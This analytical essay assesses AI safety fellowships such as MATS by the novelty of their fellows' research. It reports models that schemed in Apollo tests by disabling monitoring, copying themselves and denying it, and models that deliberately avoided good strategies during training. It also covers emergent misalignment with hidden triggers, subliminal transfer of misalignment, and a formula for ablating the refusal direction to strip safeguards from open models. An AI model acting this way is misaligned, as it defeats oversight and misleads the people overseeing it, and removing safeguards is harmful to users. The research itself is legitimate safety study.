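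The method soon attracted many more researchers. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with the practical task of detecting users who want a model to do something harmful. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit its training data, and one that used about 20 entries fit it but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

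Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. They had still found the tools useful for spotting flaws in a dataset, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched even that sort of result with simpler methods.

Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau, MATS fellows in summer 2024, used sparse autoencoders to make models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They could remove some of the knowledge, but when they targeted several topics at once, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method. The project extended an established direction, and it was also a good test of that direction, because its findings were among the results that influenced a DeepMind team's decision to move researchers to other work.

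Research on sparse autoencoders has shifted from how to build better ones to when to use them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) critically surveys the literature, including whether the tools are useful.

### Steering a model through its activations

If a concept has a direction, a researcher can push the model along it. The simplest recipe starts by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The result is a steering vector v. While the model writes, the researcher replaces its activations a with

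a′ = a + kv

where k sets the strength of the push. Adding the Love-minus-Hate vector makes the text more positive, and nobody has to retrain the model.

Alex Turner, three MATS fellows (Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini) and three other coauthors published this recipe in August 2023, according to MATS. They named the general approach activation engineering but credited steering vectors to a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues. Their recipe needs only one pair of prompts and no optimization. The project is another borderline extension, but it is closer to a new direction than the sparse autoencoder work was, because the recipe made the method easy enough for many people to try.

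Nina Panickssery, a fellow that same summer under Evan Hubinger, developed a related method called contrastive activation addition and tested it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. According to MATS, the paper won an award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Steering was an established direction, with papers from several groups, by the time Andy Arditi and Aaquib Syed joined Neel Nanda's stream for summer 2024.

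Arditi, Syed and their coauthors, one of whom was Panickssery, studied why chat models refuse harmful requests. In each of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, this formula removes it:

a′ = a − (a · r)r

For example, with activations of (3, 4) and a refusal direction of (1, 0), the formula leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The edit barely affected their other abilities. The project is an extension because it applied a known kind of method to a new behavior, but it exposed a serious weakness in how companies make open models safe.

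People now use this edit to strip the safeguards from open models. In 2026, a later MATS fellow, Aashiq Muhamed, worked on a defense with two coauthors. They planted a decoy signal that leads attackers to remove a harmless direction instead. On one Llama model, the decoy cut the success rate of an automated attack from 88.7% to 18%. Attackers who adapted to the defense still succeeded 65% of the time in the worst case.

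Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to character traits. Christina Lu, a MATS fellow in summer 2025, mapped the characters a model can play and found a direction that controls how readily the model leaves its usual role as an assistant. Her project also extends the earlier work on steering. This section leaves out the best-known example of such research, a 2025 paper on "persona vectors", because Anthropic doesn't name it among its examples of fellows' work.

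### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and six coauthors fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The team called this emergent misalignment and published the finding in February 2025. MATS lists Tan as the fellow on the paper.

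In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the models didn't become broadly misaligned. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself. In another version, the team trained models to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. Those models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have missed the problem.

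Emergent misalignment was a new research direction. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a distinct failure because the bad behavior spreads far beyond the training examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues report that experts failed to predict the result in a survey registered before publication, which is the best evidence that nobody already had the idea.

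The team that discovered emergent misalignment didn't set out to find it. In a follow-up paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues call it an unexpected phenomenon. Five of the eight original authors had recently studied whether models can describe their own habits, in work that also used models trained on insecure code. One of them, Xuchan Bao, was a MATS fellow in the summer 2024 cohort. No panel could have chosen this project for its central idea, because the idea came from a surprise in the data. A program gets results like this by letting people run experiments and follow up what they find, so it matters whether fellows can change topic midway.

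Other fellows took up the subject within months. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. A team including MATS fellows Ed Turner and Anna Soligo caused emergent misalignment with a single add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible. They got the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, down from 32 billion in earlier experiments, and raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%. Small models take little compute to run, so these improvements made the effect much easier for others to study.

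The same fellows also looked for the cause. Using nine rank-1 adapters in a larger model, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different bad data end up with similar internal representations of misalignment. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but their later work suggests that the bad behavior spreads because general misbehavior is a more stable solution and takes a smaller change to the model.

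Others have since traced the effect to characters the model could already play. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been through the bad training produced rates of up to 45.4%. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. Steering a misaligned Llama model toward honesty also helped, but less, cutting its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

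The broad effects of narrow training surprised researchers in early 2025 and became an established research direction in less than two years. Researchers still disagree about why these effects occur and how to measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. In September 2026, MATS fellow John Chen and three coauthors published a benchmark in which forecasters predict, before any training, which datasets will cause failures of this kind. It has more than 5,000 questions, and leading models do poorly on them without extra help.

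### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In Anthropic's example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. Misalignment can spread the same way, and filtering the data doesn't prevent it. The effect appears only when both models share a base model.

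Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le published the discovery of subliminal learning with their coauthors in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the experimental design. The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer containing anything other than numbers. The researcher then trains a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and asks it questions such as what its favorite animal is.

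Subliminal learning was also a new direction, since nobody seems to have published the question or this way of studying it before. It could be considered an extension of emergent misalignment, because Nief and colleagues call it a follow-up to that work. But a person reading the training data can see what is wrong with it in emergent misalignment, and can't in subliminal learning.

Its importance is less certain than its novelty. Nief and colleagues at the University of Chicago repeated the experiment on small open models and varied the rank of the LoRA add-on. The effect was weak at low ranks, grew stronger at middle ranks and faded at high ones. It disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model sees before a conversation.

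In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers at the best rank when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile and would be an unreliable way to pass on behavior.

That conclusion may not apply to every model. The original experiments worked most reliably on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how it fine-tunes them, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation holds for those models. They also got the effect with more animals than Cloud and colleagues had on open models. Still, a separate group tested the discovery thoroughly within a year, and companies that train one model on another's output now have a better idea of when the effect is a concern.

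### The learning-theoretic agenda

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's program for building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with the eventual aim of proving that a particular design is aligned. Its best-known part, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the problem that many standard guarantees assume one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. No real agent has such a hypothesis, because the world is more complicated than the agent.

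An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possibility a probability and picks the action with the best expected result. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a whole set C of probability distributions P. In the simplest case, it picks the action a that does best under the least favorable member of the set:

max over a of [min over P in C of E_P(U(a))]

Here U(a) is how good the outcome of action a is, and E_P is the average of U(a) under P. Suppose taking an umbrella guarantees 5 points, while going without one earns 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 40% goes without, because that earns 6 on average. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 30% and 70% considers the worst case, a 70% chance of rain, in which going without earns 3 on average, and takes the umbrella.

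MATS named Kosoy as a mentor for winter 2022–23 but not for the following winter. In a review of its summer 2023 program, MATS wrote that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value, and that it supports speculative agendas mainly for their "exploration value". According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, that summer's 60 fellows worked in 12 areas. About a third of the projects were on evaluations and demonstrations of capabilities and a fifth on interpretability. Agent foundations was one of the smaller areas.

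The program may even have drawn people away from the agenda. One former fellow says that without MATS, they would have been teaching themselves infra-Bayesianism, because they liked math and had no view about which parts of alignment mattered. They credit MATS with giving them a much deeper view of the problem. We can't tell from one testimonial whether the program kept them from an unproductive line of research or steered them toward its own preferences.

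The agenda doesn't seem to have failed a trial at MATS. Nobody appears to have said in advance which theorem would count for the agenda if a fellow proved it, or against the agenda if a fellow failed to. A newcomer could reproduce much of the early work on sparse autoencoders with public code and a few hours of computing, but would need months to learn enough of Kosoy's mathematics to add to it. The agenda would therefore look unproductive in a twelve-week program whether or not it was sound.

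The agenda's critics can answer that it has had years outside fellowships to win people over, and that capable researchers have looked at it and chosen other work. This counts against it to some extent. But subjects also spread because they are easy to enter, which has little to do with whether a theory is right. A fairer trial would give a few people who already know the mathematics a year to work on it, and have them agree beforehand on a result that skeptics would accept.

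### One cohort's papers, sorted

These cases are famous, which favors the programs. For a fairer sample, it helps to look at a whole cohort. MATS lists 35 papers for summer 2024, when about 90 fellows worked with 40 mentors. One is a review of open problems in interpretability, which the novelty test doesn't fit. Judged mainly by what their abstracts say about earlier work, the other 34 divide like this:

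| Class | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | 2 | Whether models can describe habits they learned in training; how quickly a defense can adapt to new jailbreaks |
| First test of a stated idea | 6 | Training on human approval that teaches models to mislead people; manipulation learned from user feedback; hidden behavior triggered by future events; hidden behavior protected by cryptography; networks built to be easier to interpret; models as insider threats |
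| Extension | 26 | Sparse autoencoders (11); other interpretability (4); evaluations (5); attacks on safeguards and defenses against them (3); theory of agents (2); control (1) |

About three-quarters of the papers are extensions, 18% are first tests and 6% open a new direction. Two of the five well-known lines above with a confirmed link to a fellowship opened a new direction (counting activation engineering and the refusal direction separately). So anyone who judges fellowships by their famous papers will greatly overestimate how often they open new directions.

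Some of these judgments are close. A strict reader could treat four of the eight papers in the upper classes as extensions: both new directions, the insider threats paper and the cryptography paper. A generous reader could raise the total to 12 by adding four extensions that followed very little earlier work. One of these studied how to manage an untrusted model when no single action would be catastrophic. Extensions are in the majority on either count.

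AI companies train models on human approval, and an old worry is that a model might learn to seem right instead of being right. Fellow Jiaxin Wen and eight coauthors ran a first test of this. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after this training. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems.

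The eleven papers on sparse autoencoders support the critics' complaint about crowding. They made up almost a third of the cohort's papers roughly a year after Cunningham's paper on the technique, and several proposed small variations on how to train the autoencoders. Most of them relied on the technique being useful, so they were far from independent bets.

A few of them tested the assumption they shared. Fellows Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Michael Pearce asked whether sparse autoencoders find a model's basic concepts. They found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that entries can often be split further. An entry for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Together with Farrell and Lau's work on forgetting, this gave people reasons to doubt the technique before DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities.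 A crowded direction needs some projects like these, but it probably doesn't need eleven papers at once.

Citation counts separate the classes only weakly. By MATS's figures, the eight papers that were new directions or first tests have a median of 23 citations, and the extensions have a median of 14. The most cited paper by far is an extension, the one on the refusal direction, with 389 citations, almost a third of the list's total. With so few papers and such uneven counts, the gap between the medians could easily be due to chance.

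The list is also incomplete. It omits a prize-winning paper on AI debate that MATS mentions in its description of the cohort. It also omits projects that never produced a paper, which could include both ambitious attempts that failed and minor extensions of earlier work. If unusual projects were less likely to produce papers, new work made up a larger share of all projects than of the papers.

Two papers on the list are credited to more than one program. Anthropic credits its fellows with the study of insider threats, while MATS lists three of the study's authors as fellows from summer 2024. Anthropic also credits an "Anthropic fellow" with what appears to be the same jailbreak defense that MATS lists. But Anthropic published that paper in November 2024, a month before it announced its fellowship, so MATS has the better claim. A total of the programs' achievements should count each paper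 once, even if several programs take credit for it.

The following summer's cohort is a useful check because every fellow had to contribute to a poster session, whether or not their project led to a paper. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (MATS, 2025) describes 71 posters by 98 fellows. Only one poster mentions sparse autoencoders. Papers and posters are not quite comparable, but a fall from almost a third to about 1% is large enough to suggest that mentors and fellows moved on quickly once the evidence shifted against the technique.

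The posters' short descriptions include too little about earlier work to classify every project, but several look like first tests of an idea. One team trained models to avoid trying good strategies during training, so that the training couldn't reinforce those strategies. People had discussed this danger before anyone built an example. Tim Chan tested how well models can predict each other's choices without communicating, which matters to a mostly theoretical literature on cooperation. Emil Ryd's poster described the first work on "diffuse AI control", where a weaker AI helps to train a stronger one that may be doing its work badly on purpose. Anthropic published a paper on diffuse control in June 2026, so people were still working on at least one of these ideas a year later.

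## What the figures on papers, jobs and new organizations show

Sorting a cohort's papers by novelty takes a lot of reading. The programs report simpler figures, mainly how many papers their fellows have written and how many fellows now work in AI safety. Most of these figures look good, but they cover different groups of fellows, and a percentage can change a great deal depending on which fellows are counted.

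### Papers and citations

MATS has updated its totals several times since autumn 2025:

| When | Fellows | Papers | Citations | Alumni working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| Late 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | About 80% |
| June 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| Autumn 2026 | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 75% |

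In autumn 2025, MATS counted only preprints on one server, which may be why the total had already jumped when MATS next advertised for applicants. The June figures come from *Apply by Jun. 7*, a notice by MATS staff member Dhan (2026). Between June and autumn, citations rose by more than half while the number of papers rose by about a tenth. Twenty new papers could hardly have gathered 6,700 citations in a few months, so either older papers gained many citations or MATS changed how it counts.

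The latest figures from MATS include an h-index of 59, which means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. The other 160 or so of the 220 papers therefore have fewer than 60 citations each.

The drop from 80% to 75% in the last column may reflect which alumni were counted rather than worse outcomes. The 80% in Dhan's notice excludes everyone who finished in 2025 or later, and MATS gives no such cutoff for the 75%. Recent alumni have had less time to find a job, so including them would lower the share even if every cohort eventually did equally well.

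Counting the fellows who published is more useful than counting papers, because one productive person can write ten. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, on the same unsigned site as the analysis of MATS's selection process, lists 199 fellows whose last MATS phase fell in one of three cohorts, from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25. By spring 2026, 146 of them (73%) had published at least one paper. The share was 62% for fellows who stopped after the main program and 84% for those who continued into an extension. Extension fellows had more time and MATS had picked them for their promise, so the extension may explain only part of the difference.

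In the same data, fellows from newer cohorts were much less likely to have a paper, but they had also had less time to publish one. Of the 87 fellows from the winter 2026 cohort, 12 had a paper after about six months, while the summer 2024 cohort had had about two years to publish.

Mentors' forecasts were a little more optimistic than this. After the winter 2023–24 program, according to MATS, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference within a year. By spring 2026, 65% of the fellows listed under that cohort had published a paper of any kind. The forecasts are a poor substitute for counting papers, though the two groups aren't identical and mentors were judging what fellows could publish, not what they would.

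### What the 2024 survey can bear

The most detailed account of what happens to MATS fellows is a survey from 2024. MATS wrote to alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research and 68% had published alignment research during or since the program.

More than half the alumni didn't answer, and nobody knows what they were doing. If *s* is the share of respondents in alignment work, *q* the share among everyone else, and *r* the response rate, the true share is

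*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

With *r* = 0.46 and *s* = 0.78, the first part is 0.36, so the true share was 36% if none of the alumni who didn't respond worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

The survey can support the weaker claim that more than half of all alumni were in alignment work. This holds if at least 27% of those who didn't respond were too, which seems likely for people who had gone through a competitive program in the subject. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, the true share was 57%. The true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field probably feel less inclined to fill in a survey about it.

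MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. It does not explain how it got the later figure of 80%, which may come from that search. If so, the survey was not far off.

The 78% also combines the roughly 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who were doing research on their own. By the same arithmetic, between 23% and 77% of all alumni had an alignment job or internship. The independent researchers are more relevant to exploration because they don't have to work through an employer's list of projects, though they may also have been between jobs.

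The publication figure has a similar range, from 31% to 85%, and includes informal work. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place.

MATS also asked respondents what difference the program had made, and 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Those answers express quite different levels of confidence, but MATS doesn't report them separately. About 10% said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it made the publication much better.

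A few answers were about research direction. One respondent said that without MATS they would probably have later spent some time on agent foundations, an area critics accuse MATS of neglecting. This is only one case, but it suggests that a program can add papers in one direction by taking people away from another.

### Two more surveys of MATS fellows

About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had taken part and reached 18 of them. Of these, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. Depending on how many of the other 18 were too, the share for all 36 was between 31% and 81%.

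Some of the other results differ between MATS's summary and its main text. About 75% of fellows had published something, such as a paper, forum post or code. In the summary, 57% of that group had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the whole cohort. In the main text, 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. The share working at established safety organizations is 6% in the summary and about 17% in the main text, a difference of two people among the 18.

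Three of the 18 had no job, which MATS called a partial failure of its process for helping people leave the program. Most fellows had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. A third of the group were doing independent research and another 22% were in doctoral programs, so more than half could probably choose much of their own work. Some of the independent researchers were doing this only while they looked for something permanent.

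A larger alumni survey followed in 2025, but its results need even more care and aren't a safe guide to where alumni work. MATS received 123 replies from people who chose to respond, and the text of the unsigned write-up doesn't match its tables. The text puts 50% to 80% or more of respondents at a safety organization, while the table puts the share at 83% to 100% in every cohort. The table also puts 50% to 100% of each cohort at a leading AI company. For the 18 people in the latest group, the table lists 94% at a safety organization and 100% at an AI company. Some people might count a company's safety team as both, but the column could also record something other than current jobs.

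The write-up is also inconsistent about what alumni credit for their success. The text says that connections and a stronger résumé dominate, and that people mention skills less often. In the table, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The text makes more sense if the writer combined the three categories related to contacts and credentials, which total 75 mentions. Respondents evidently valued skills as well as contacts and credentials, and the survey can't show which mattered more.

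### Astra and Anthropic

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at employers including AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes, but it doesn't say how many people were in that cohort. The cohort began in early 2024, so its members have had more than two years to find these jobs. There is no matching figure for later cohorts.

Anthropic's reported publication and hiring rates have fallen as its fellowship program has grown. It earlier reported that 80% of fellows in one early cohort produced papers and that over 40% of fellows joined the company. It now says that over 65% of its 200-plus fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts joined the staff to work on AI safety. The newer figures include people who finished recently and may still be writing up their results, so the drop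 doesn't show that later fellows are weaker. If the 35% applies to all 200, Anthropic has hired at least 70 fellows, probably far more than when the percentage was higher.

These rates are high, but some of the fellows would have found similar jobs anyway. None of the three programs has published results for comparable applicants it rejected, such as those who narrowly missed admission.

### Why none of this measures novelty

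A program's publication rate does not measure whether its fellows explored new research directions. The rate would be 100% even if every fellow published a paper that repeated a known experiment. In the summer 2024 MATS cohort, about three-quarters of the listed papers extended established directions, and these count toward the publication rate the same as the rest.

Citation counts can even favor a paper in a crowded area over the first paper in a new one, because a paper can collect many citations only if many people are writing about something related. If 300 papers a year appear on one topic and each has a 5% chance of citing a typical earlier paper, that paper gains an average of 15 citations a year. On a topic with ten papers a year, even a paper that everyone cites gains only ten. A new direction catches up if it becomes popular, as emergent misalignment did, but that takes time.

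A failed project can be useful and still do badly on every measure. A fellow who shows that a method doesn't work may get no paper out of it, and researchers who drop the idea as a result have no reason to cite the fellow. Even the program may lose track of the work. During the spring 2024 extension, some new fellows were building on an earlier fellow's research without knowing about it, and MATS regretted that its staff hadn't introduced them sooner.

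A job offer shows that an employer wanted the person. Since most safety teams want Iterators, we would expect a program that trains people to extend existing work to have a high hiring rate.

Hiring can still help test a research direction if an employer hires a fellow to continue a promising project, because the employer would have looked at the result and decided that the direction was worth paying for. But employers also hire fellows for other work. Johannes Treutlein, a MATS fellow in summer 2022, helped write a paper on how to get useful and safe answers from a powerful AI that only makes predictions. MATS includes this among the agendas its fellows helped develop. Treutlein went on to a doctorate and since 2024 has worked at Anthropic on stress-testing alignment techniques. The published hiring rates don't separate the two kinds of hire. A better figure would be the share of fellows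 whose employer paid for more work on their fellowship project.

### Jobs at AI companies

Anthropic counts it as a success when fellows join its staff. Some people worried about AI think a fellowship may do harm if it supplies workers to the companies building the most powerful systems. Commenters argued about this in 2024 below MATS's retrospective of its winter 2023–24 program.

One Google DeepMind employee, who admitted to being biased, argued that whoever builds human-level AI had better have an excellent alignment team. Some research requires access to the most advanced models, and early-career researchers can learn more engineering at a large company than elsewhere. The employee distinguished safety teams from capabilities teams, which make models more capable, and agreed that it would be bad if fellows joined the capabilities teams.

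A critic questioned whether training people for the big companies was the most useful thing a program like MATS could do. Fellows might want these jobs for the money and status, and MATS influences what they want by choosing the mentors. MATS replied that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. This did not reassure the critic, because many of those mentors work at the same companies or closely with them, and would be unlikely to see such a career as a warning sign.

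A more basic objection is that research on making today's models obedient also makes them easier to sell, and the extra revenue pays for more powerful models. If the same techniques fail on systems much smarter than people, a safety team may have shortened the time available to find better techniques. People who believe this won't be reassured that a fellow works on alignment.

Much of the argument over numbers concerns alumni who work directly on making AI more capable. MATS first reported that five respondents to its 2024 survey, or 7%, did such work, then corrected this to one person, or 1.4%. Two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had answered too late to be included in the other statistics. The correction is reasonable, but it makes a small number look more exact than it is. Of the three alumni who finished in the survey period, two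 worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, although one of them combined it with alignment. MATS has since put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1, which suggests that the survey undercounted alumni in capabilities jobs.

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) estimated that one additional safety researcher makes up for 5 to 10 additional capabilities researchers, because far fewer people work on safety. On that estimate, MATS would have roughly broken even if it had sent five people into capabilities work for each one in safety, so a ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of safety leaves a large margin.

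One commenter illustrated the reasoning with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends mainly on how soon powerful AI arrives, 500 more capabilities researchers could do harm even if the ratio improves. The example also assumes that each person belongs clearly on one side, which critics of company safety teams dispute.

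Kidd reports in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that 87% of alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute. The number who end up at companies probably depends a good deal on who has jobs to offer, not just on what alumni prefer.

The companies have computing power and unreleased models, which some new ideas need and which give them an advantage in exploration over a nonprofit with three staff. But a company is unlikely to pursue a direction that would embarrass it or that seems useless for its own models. So if most fellows joined two or three companies, the field would depend heavily on those companies' judgment about what to try.

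### New organizations

Some directions may be too large for a fellowship and only take shape afterward. If so, the organizations that former fellows founded are the best place to look for them. MATS says about 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active. There were roughly 270 such alumni, so this is perhaps 27 people and a smaller number of organizations. MATS names Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs and Theorem among them.

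The word "active" leaves out organizations that closed. That makes sense for measuring success, but a measure of how much alumni explored would also include the failures. A startup also doesn't need a new research direction, since it can sell a product, do policy work, or do more of what others already do.

### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, who had a background in machine learning, joined MATS in winter 2022–23 with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. His published work from this period was about how small neural networks learn. It covered double descent, a puzzling pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, and a measure of how much of a network's capacity goes to individual training examples. Both lines of work extended recent research by others.

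In 2023 Hobbhahn and others founded Apollo Research in London, with Hobbhahn as chief executive. It became known for testing whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. In experiments published in December 2024, Apollo gave leading models a goal, then let them discover that their developers had other plans. Several models sometimes tried to switch off the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and some later denied it.

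Someone who read only Hobbhahn's fellowship work would not have predicted this. The subject is much closer to the work of his mentor, Hubinger, who had been writing for years about AI systems that might deceive the people training them. By the novelty test, Apollo's early experiments were probably first tests of a stated idea rather than a new direction. A testbed should still produce experiments like these, because they turned a theoretical worry into something people could measure.

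Hobbhahn says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have a similar agenda and are also pleasant to work with. MATS let future colleagues get to know each other and watch each other's research "without having to commit to anything in particular".

Hobbhahn's statement is good evidence about the organization, because he was there and describes a specific way in which the program helped. He also mentors for MATS and has advised it on choosing mentors, so he isn't a neutral witness, and MATS chose to publish his statement. The statement is much weaker evidence about the research. Without Apollo, other people would probably have tested models for deception, since several groups were already worried about it and the models were becoming good enough to test. It is hard to guess how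 much later that would have happened.

His account fits a 2024 MATS survey in which 82% of other alumni described their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. If organizations grow out of friendships between fellows, putting a hundred people in one building may do more to start new research directions than any of their assigned projects.

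### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how a model changes during training, in the hope of catching abilities and habits as they form, whereas most interpretability research examines a finished model. If a tendency to deceive appeared at one identifiable stage, researchers could study what changed then instead of searching through the finished model.

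The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Neural networks are models of this kind. An important quantity in the theory is the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss, or error, is within a small amount ε of the lowest possible. Leaving aside a logarithmic correction, the volume they fill shrinks with ε like this:

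V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

A low λ means many nearby settings do almost equally well, and in the theory, such a solution counts as simpler. For example, if a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y makes no difference, they form a strip with a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold.

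The theory also gives a reason why learning might happen in stages. After *n* training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner favors the region of parameter settings with the lowest value of

*n* × L + λ × log *n*

where L is the lowest average loss in that region. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.20 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.15 and a λ of 60. At 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 269 and the complex one 564, so the learner favors the simple one. At 100,000 examples the scores are about 20,115 and 15,691, and it favors the complex one. The switch comes at around 9,100 examples. The learner moves from one kind of solution to another, so its behavior could change quite suddenly.

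Real networks don't learn in this ideal way, so researchers have to check whether the theory still helps. They estimate λ at many points in training and look for changes that coincide with new behavior. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this with a small language model and found distinct stages. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

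Hoogland, now the executive director of Timaeus, was a MATS fellow in the same winter as Hobbhahn and stayed for the extension. According to MATS's biography of him, he was in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. During this period he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train, then helped organize two conferences, which led to the developmental interpretability agenda on which Timaeus was founded. As far as his biography shows, the agenda began during his time at MATS but did not come from a project that MATS or his mentor had assigned.

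Of the spinoff organizations here, Timaeus has the best claim to having started a new research direction. Watanabe's theory was much older, and mathematicians had already begun to apply it to neural networks. But when Hoogland's fellowship started, nobody had published a program for using it to watch for safety problems during training. It is still unclear whether the direction will prove useful, because a method that finds stages in a small model may not find anything dangerous in a large one.

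In the 2024 survey, the respondent who reported the founding of Timaeus said it was "very hard to say" how much MATS had contributed. Something like the agenda would probably have come about anyway, the respondent wrote, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". In the same survey, an alumnus thought the two conferences probably would not have happened in any form without MATS. The modesty of these answers makes them easier to believe. If they are right, MATS sped up a research direction but was not necessary to it. Even a year matters a lot to people who think human-level AI could be less than ten years away.

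Hobbhahn and Hoogland had the same mentor and were in the same cohort, but Hobbhahn went on to test how finished models behave and Hoogland to study how models form. Their stream would count as one bet under the earlier estimate of a cohort's independent bets. That may be fair for projects during the program, but it underestimates how much fellows' research can diverge afterward.

### Other organizations

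PRISM Eval is closer to product development. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who came to MATS with no academic background, worked on pre-release tests of GPT-4, then co-founded PRISM Eval and built an automated system designed to provoke bad behavior from AI models. According to the survey answer about PRISM Eval, MATS sped up its founding by more than six months and made the result much better, and possibly no version would have existed otherwise. Many people were already working on automated attacks on models, so PRISM Eval added a tool to an established direction. Feuillade-Montixi has since moved to another startup, WeaveMind.

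Thomas Larsen, the fellow who might otherwise have spent his time on infra-Bayesianism, eventually left technical research. At MATS he worked with John Wentworth and later Nate Soares, both known for theoretical research, and wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. After a period at MIRI, he founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. What he learned about alignment at MATS may well have influenced that decision. The Center belongs in a count of organizations founded by alumni, but it isn't evidence that a technical direction grew out of the fellowship.

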